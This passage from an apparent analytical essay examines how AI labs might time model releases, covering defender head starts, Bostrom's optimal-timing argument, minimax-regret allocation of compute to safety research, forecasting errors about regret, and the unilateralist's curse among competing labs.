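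The team repeated the calculation 150 times for each of four new models, each time drawing different estimates of what the models can do. Giving defenders a head start beat both a general release and a complete hold in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws. The median head start ranged from 11 to 25 weeks. In a version with two flaws at stake, the best head start for Mythos was 24 weeks. Anthropic opened a successor to the public after nine weeks but kept restricting the hacking abilities.

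The percentages are less reliable than they look, because the estimates came from five imaginary security experts, all played by the same language model, and the draws cover only the disagreement among those five. The calculation also assumes that the lab counts the defenders' losses as its own and that attackers cannot get early access. The second assumption failed for Mythos, which an unauthorised group accessed on the day Anthropic announced it. The argument about who finishes first does not depend on the exact figures. It applies to software that people can repair, but less clearly to dangers such as biological weapons, for which a few weeks' warning may not be enough to prepare a defence.

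### The cost of waiting to people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to calculations that treat waiting as safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and very advanced AI might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the choice between waiting and going ahead to that of a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation.

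The simplest version considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

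Bostrom does not recommend a launch at 97 per cent. Richer versions of the model allow safety to improve with time, give less weight to distant years, and value each extra year less when a life is already long. In these versions, delaying is often worthwhile, usually by less than ten years. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. For many settings, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

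This identifies a loss that managers are unlikely to regret because, as with drug approval (Section 7), nobody can name the patients who would have lived. It does not justify racing, though, since a close rival makes the pause just before launch the hardest part of the plan to keep.

The calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and Bostrom warns in a preface that the best timing overall depends on factors the paper does not cover. Counting future people can change the answer a good deal. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. Someone can also reject Bostrom's conclusion without appealing to future people. Häggström, aged 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he fears dying in an AI catastrophe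 before 65, and he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Choosing computing shares by minimax regret

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to the decision of a regulator who must divide a lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator has to set the shares before learning which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In some, the research is weak, in some it becomes outdated as models improve, and in some it also makes models more capable.

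For each possible division, Gan calculates how much higher the probability of catastrophe would be than if the regulator had known the truth. The regulator then picks the division whose largest excess is smallest. If customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of their services during the takeoff, and can use the lab's spare computing afterwards, the regulator assigns 50 per cent to capability, 14.5 per cent to safety and 35.5 per cent to customers. Safety research gets almost three times its starting share of 5 per cent, and the increase comes entirely from the customers' share.

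In ten of the 13 cases, the regulator does only slightly worse than it would if it knew the truth. In the other three, safety research also speeds up capability research, and the largest regret is 5.9 percentage points. In that case, the chosen shares leave a 36.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, while an informed regulator could have reduced it to 30.3 per cent.

A choice can carry little regret and still be very dangerous. In one of the 13 cases, the danger continues after the takeoff, and the chosen shares leave a 99.25 per cent chance of catastrophe with zero regret, because no other permitted division would have done better. Managers who considered only whether they would regret their choice could be content with a near-certain catastrophe when they should have asked for better options.

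The exercise also shows that minimax regret comes close to expected value when the chosen option's largest regret is small. An option's expected regret is an average of its possible regrets, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. An option whose largest regret is 0.28 points therefore falls short of the best expected value by at most 0.28 points, whatever the true probabilities are. In the release example of Section 2, even the better option had a largest regret of 10, so this guarantee was weak.

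### Wrong forecasts of regret

People may also be wrong about how much regret they will feel. *Looking Forward to Looking Backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) compared forecasts with experience in four studies. Students expected to feel much more regret if they lost a contest narrowly than if they lost it clearly, and Underground passengers expected the same about missing a train. Among people who had really lost or missed a train, the margin mattered less than forecast. The researchers concluded that people who pay to avoid regret may be buying emotional insurance they do not need.

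Later work raised doubts about how general such errors are. Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that many studies of emotional forecasts had compared answers to two different questions. Forecasters thought about how they would feel about the event, while people who had lived through it reported how they felt in general. When the researchers asked specifically about feelings towards the event, the forecasts were more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that people overestimated their feelings even in studies without that problem.

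If managers overestimated both feared regrets by the same factor, their release threshold would not change, because it depends only on the ratio between them. The train and contest studies concern near misses, which for a lab would mean losing to a rival by a few days. Managers who greatly overestimate how much a narrow defeat will hurt are likely to hurry when a rival's launch is close. They may also overestimate how much they would lose, as the structural biologists in Section 3 did.

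Lowering forecasts of regret in the same way would be a mistake when the regret is about causing harm. After a model has injured people, managers might well forgive themselves sooner than they expected, but the injuries would be just as bad. Managers who overestimate their future guilt and regret may therefore cause less harm than those who predict them accurately.

### When the most optimistic lab decides

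Even if labs judged the risks correctly on average, they could still release too early as a group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone. Each party estimates the step's value, the estimates differ, and the party with the highest estimate acts.

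Suppose a dangerous model is not worth releasing, and each lab that could release it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that it is. If the labs make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one releases it grows with their number:

| Labs able to release | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

If five labs had to decide by majority vote, the chance of a mistaken release would be below 1 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each party give some weight to what the others think before acting alone. A lab that is the only one willing to release a model has some reason to suspect it has overlooked a danger. In practice, labs rely on similar tests and may all overlook the same danger, in which case the number of labs matters less and a vote also gives less protection.

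The same reasoning applies to regret. If four labs have a release threshold of 10 per cent, and a fifth has a threshold of 18.2 per cent because its managers give double weight to regret at being beaten, the fifth lab's threshold determines when the first such model appears. Its release may then lead the others to release too, as in the regret game. A lab whose managers give extra weight to regret at causing harm cannot offset this by waiting, because waiting does not stop other labs from releasing.

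The curse works in the other direction when any one party can block a step. If every director of a lab had a veto over releases, the most pessimistic one would decide, and the lab would hold back some models that were worth releasing.

### When regret and expected value agree

Choices weighted by regret match expected value for society if all the conditions below hold. For the private standard, the first condition can be dropped and managers need only count their own lab's gains and losses.

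| Condition | How it can fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Managers count everyone's gains and losses | They leave out harm to the public | Haste |
| | They leave out benefits to customers and patients | Delay |
| They weigh each regret in proportion to its size | They give extra weight to being beaten | Haste |
| | They give extra weight to causing harm | Delay |
| | They give extra weight to large regrets of any kind | Delay if the worst regret comes from releasing, haste if it comes from holding |
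| They use sound probabilities | They overestimate the rival's chances or what losing would cost | Haste |
| | They overestimate the danger | Delay |
| | They use minimax regret and treat remote dangers like likely ones | Usually delay |
| They count results that nobody will tell them about | They overlook untraceable harm | Haste |
| | They overlook a success they will never hear of | Delay |
| They count outcomes that leave nobody to feel regret | They give extinction no weight | Haste |
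| They allow for rivals' reactions | They assume that rivals will race whatever they do | Haste |
| They ignore options that nobody would choose | A reckless proposal makes holding look worse | Haste |
| | A proposal with an unrealistic promise of safety makes releasing look worse | Delay |
| The labs decide together | Any one lab can release | Haste |
| | Any one party can block a release | Delay |

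Failures can cancel out. Managers who overlook untraceable harm but overweight visible harm might end up close to the right threshold by accident. The table cannot show which failures are largest. However, competition among labs is a structural reason to expect them to release too early, because the first lab to release decides for the rest. A company that faces full liability and has no close rival is more likely to err by delaying.

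### Can regret correct other mistakes?

A defender of regret can use such accidents as an argument. If managers are known to be overconfident, or if their accounts leave out part of the harm, a strong dread of causing harm may bring them closer to the right decision than a cool calculation would.

Choices weighted by regret can agree with expected value when the weight offsets an error in the managers' estimates. In Section 7, double weight on regret at causing harm lowered a lab's threshold from 10 to 5.3 per cent. If the managers had counted only half of the damage, 5.3 per cent would be the correct threshold. The double weight would also lead to the correct choice if they had counted all the damage but always put the odds of harm at half their true value.

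But the extra weight corrects a decision only if it matches the harm that was left out. The same managers would apply their double weight to a medical model whose harms they had counted in full, and patients would wait for no good reason. Regret is also weakest for the harms that a lab's accounts are most likely to omit, such as diffuse fraud and extinction (Section 5). A lab that knows its accounts are incomplete does better to estimate the missing harm and add it. Where nobody can estimate the harm, giving it some extra weight is probably better than treating it as zero.

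Regret at being beaten is harder to defend in this way. A rival gains much of what the lab loses to it, and that part of the loss cancels out when the labs' payoffs are added together. The regret could still stand in for a real benefit that the lab has overlooked, such as an earlier cure for people who are ill now. But managers fear a rival most when it is about to launch a similar model, which is when waiting would harm those patients least.
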